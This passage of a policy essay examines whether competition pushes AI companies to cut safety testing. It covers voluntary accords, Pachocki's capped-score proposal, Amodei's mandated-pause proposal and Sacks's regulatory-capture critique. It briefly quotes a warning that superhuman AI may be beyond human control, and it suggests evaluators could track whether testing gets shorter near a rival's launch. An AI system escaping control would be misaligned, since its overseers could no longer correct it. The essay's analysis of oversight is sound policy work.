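On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, with another exchange due by November, Axios and Reuters reported that month. Four days later, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. Neither arrangement limits what anyone may build, though the incident channel could help keep a crisis from escalating.

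### Alone and together

Companies then began to propose limits. In November Pachocki suggested that companies agree on a measure of how well a model predicts text and not exceed a set score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) points out that he named no first threshold, that rivals would have to trust one another's numbers, and that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. A company could therefore respect the limit and still compete to build more capable models.

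*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that Congress require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days voluntarily, with an exemption for safety research. That is only about a fifth of the delay it wants the law to impose on everyone. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would behave in much this way. Anthropic may also just be testing a rule before recommending a longer one, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment.

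OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how much more intelligent than humans AI may become. They warned that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article. The article also reports no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

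David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals regulatory capture, because large companies can afford to comply with such rules and small ones can't. Karpf was willing to take Amodei's concern seriously, but objected to letting the industry, and especially the leading company, decide how fast everyone may go. A leading company would ask for a speed limit whether it wanted to keep its lead or feared a race, so the request doesn't reveal its motive. A rule that imposed the same costs on small developers would fit Sacks's explanation better than one that applied only to the most capable models.

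### Other reasons for restraint

Companies may be careful for reasons that have little to do with whether they can escape a race. Accidents frighten them, courts and investors can punish them, and their own staff can push for caution. Shortly before the second essay was published, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

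Competition for staff may improve safety. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but points out that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, which encourages others to race as well.

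The evidence for the structural prediction has the same weakness. OpenAI might have shortened its reviews, and Anthropic might have rewritten its policy, even without serious competitors. Nobody can observe the same company without its rivals. The public also sees mostly what companies choose to disclose, and they probably disclose more of their pauses than of the tests they skipped.

The embedded evaluators could provide better evidence if companies let them publish what they find. They could record how long each company tests its models, and whether it tests them for less time when a rival is about to release something. If companies kept up their precautions after falling behind, that would be much stronger evidence against the structural prediction than a pause by the leader. If companies' tests repeatedly got shorter as a competitor's launch approached, and better methods didn't explain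 it, that would support the prediction in a way that policy documents and essays can't.
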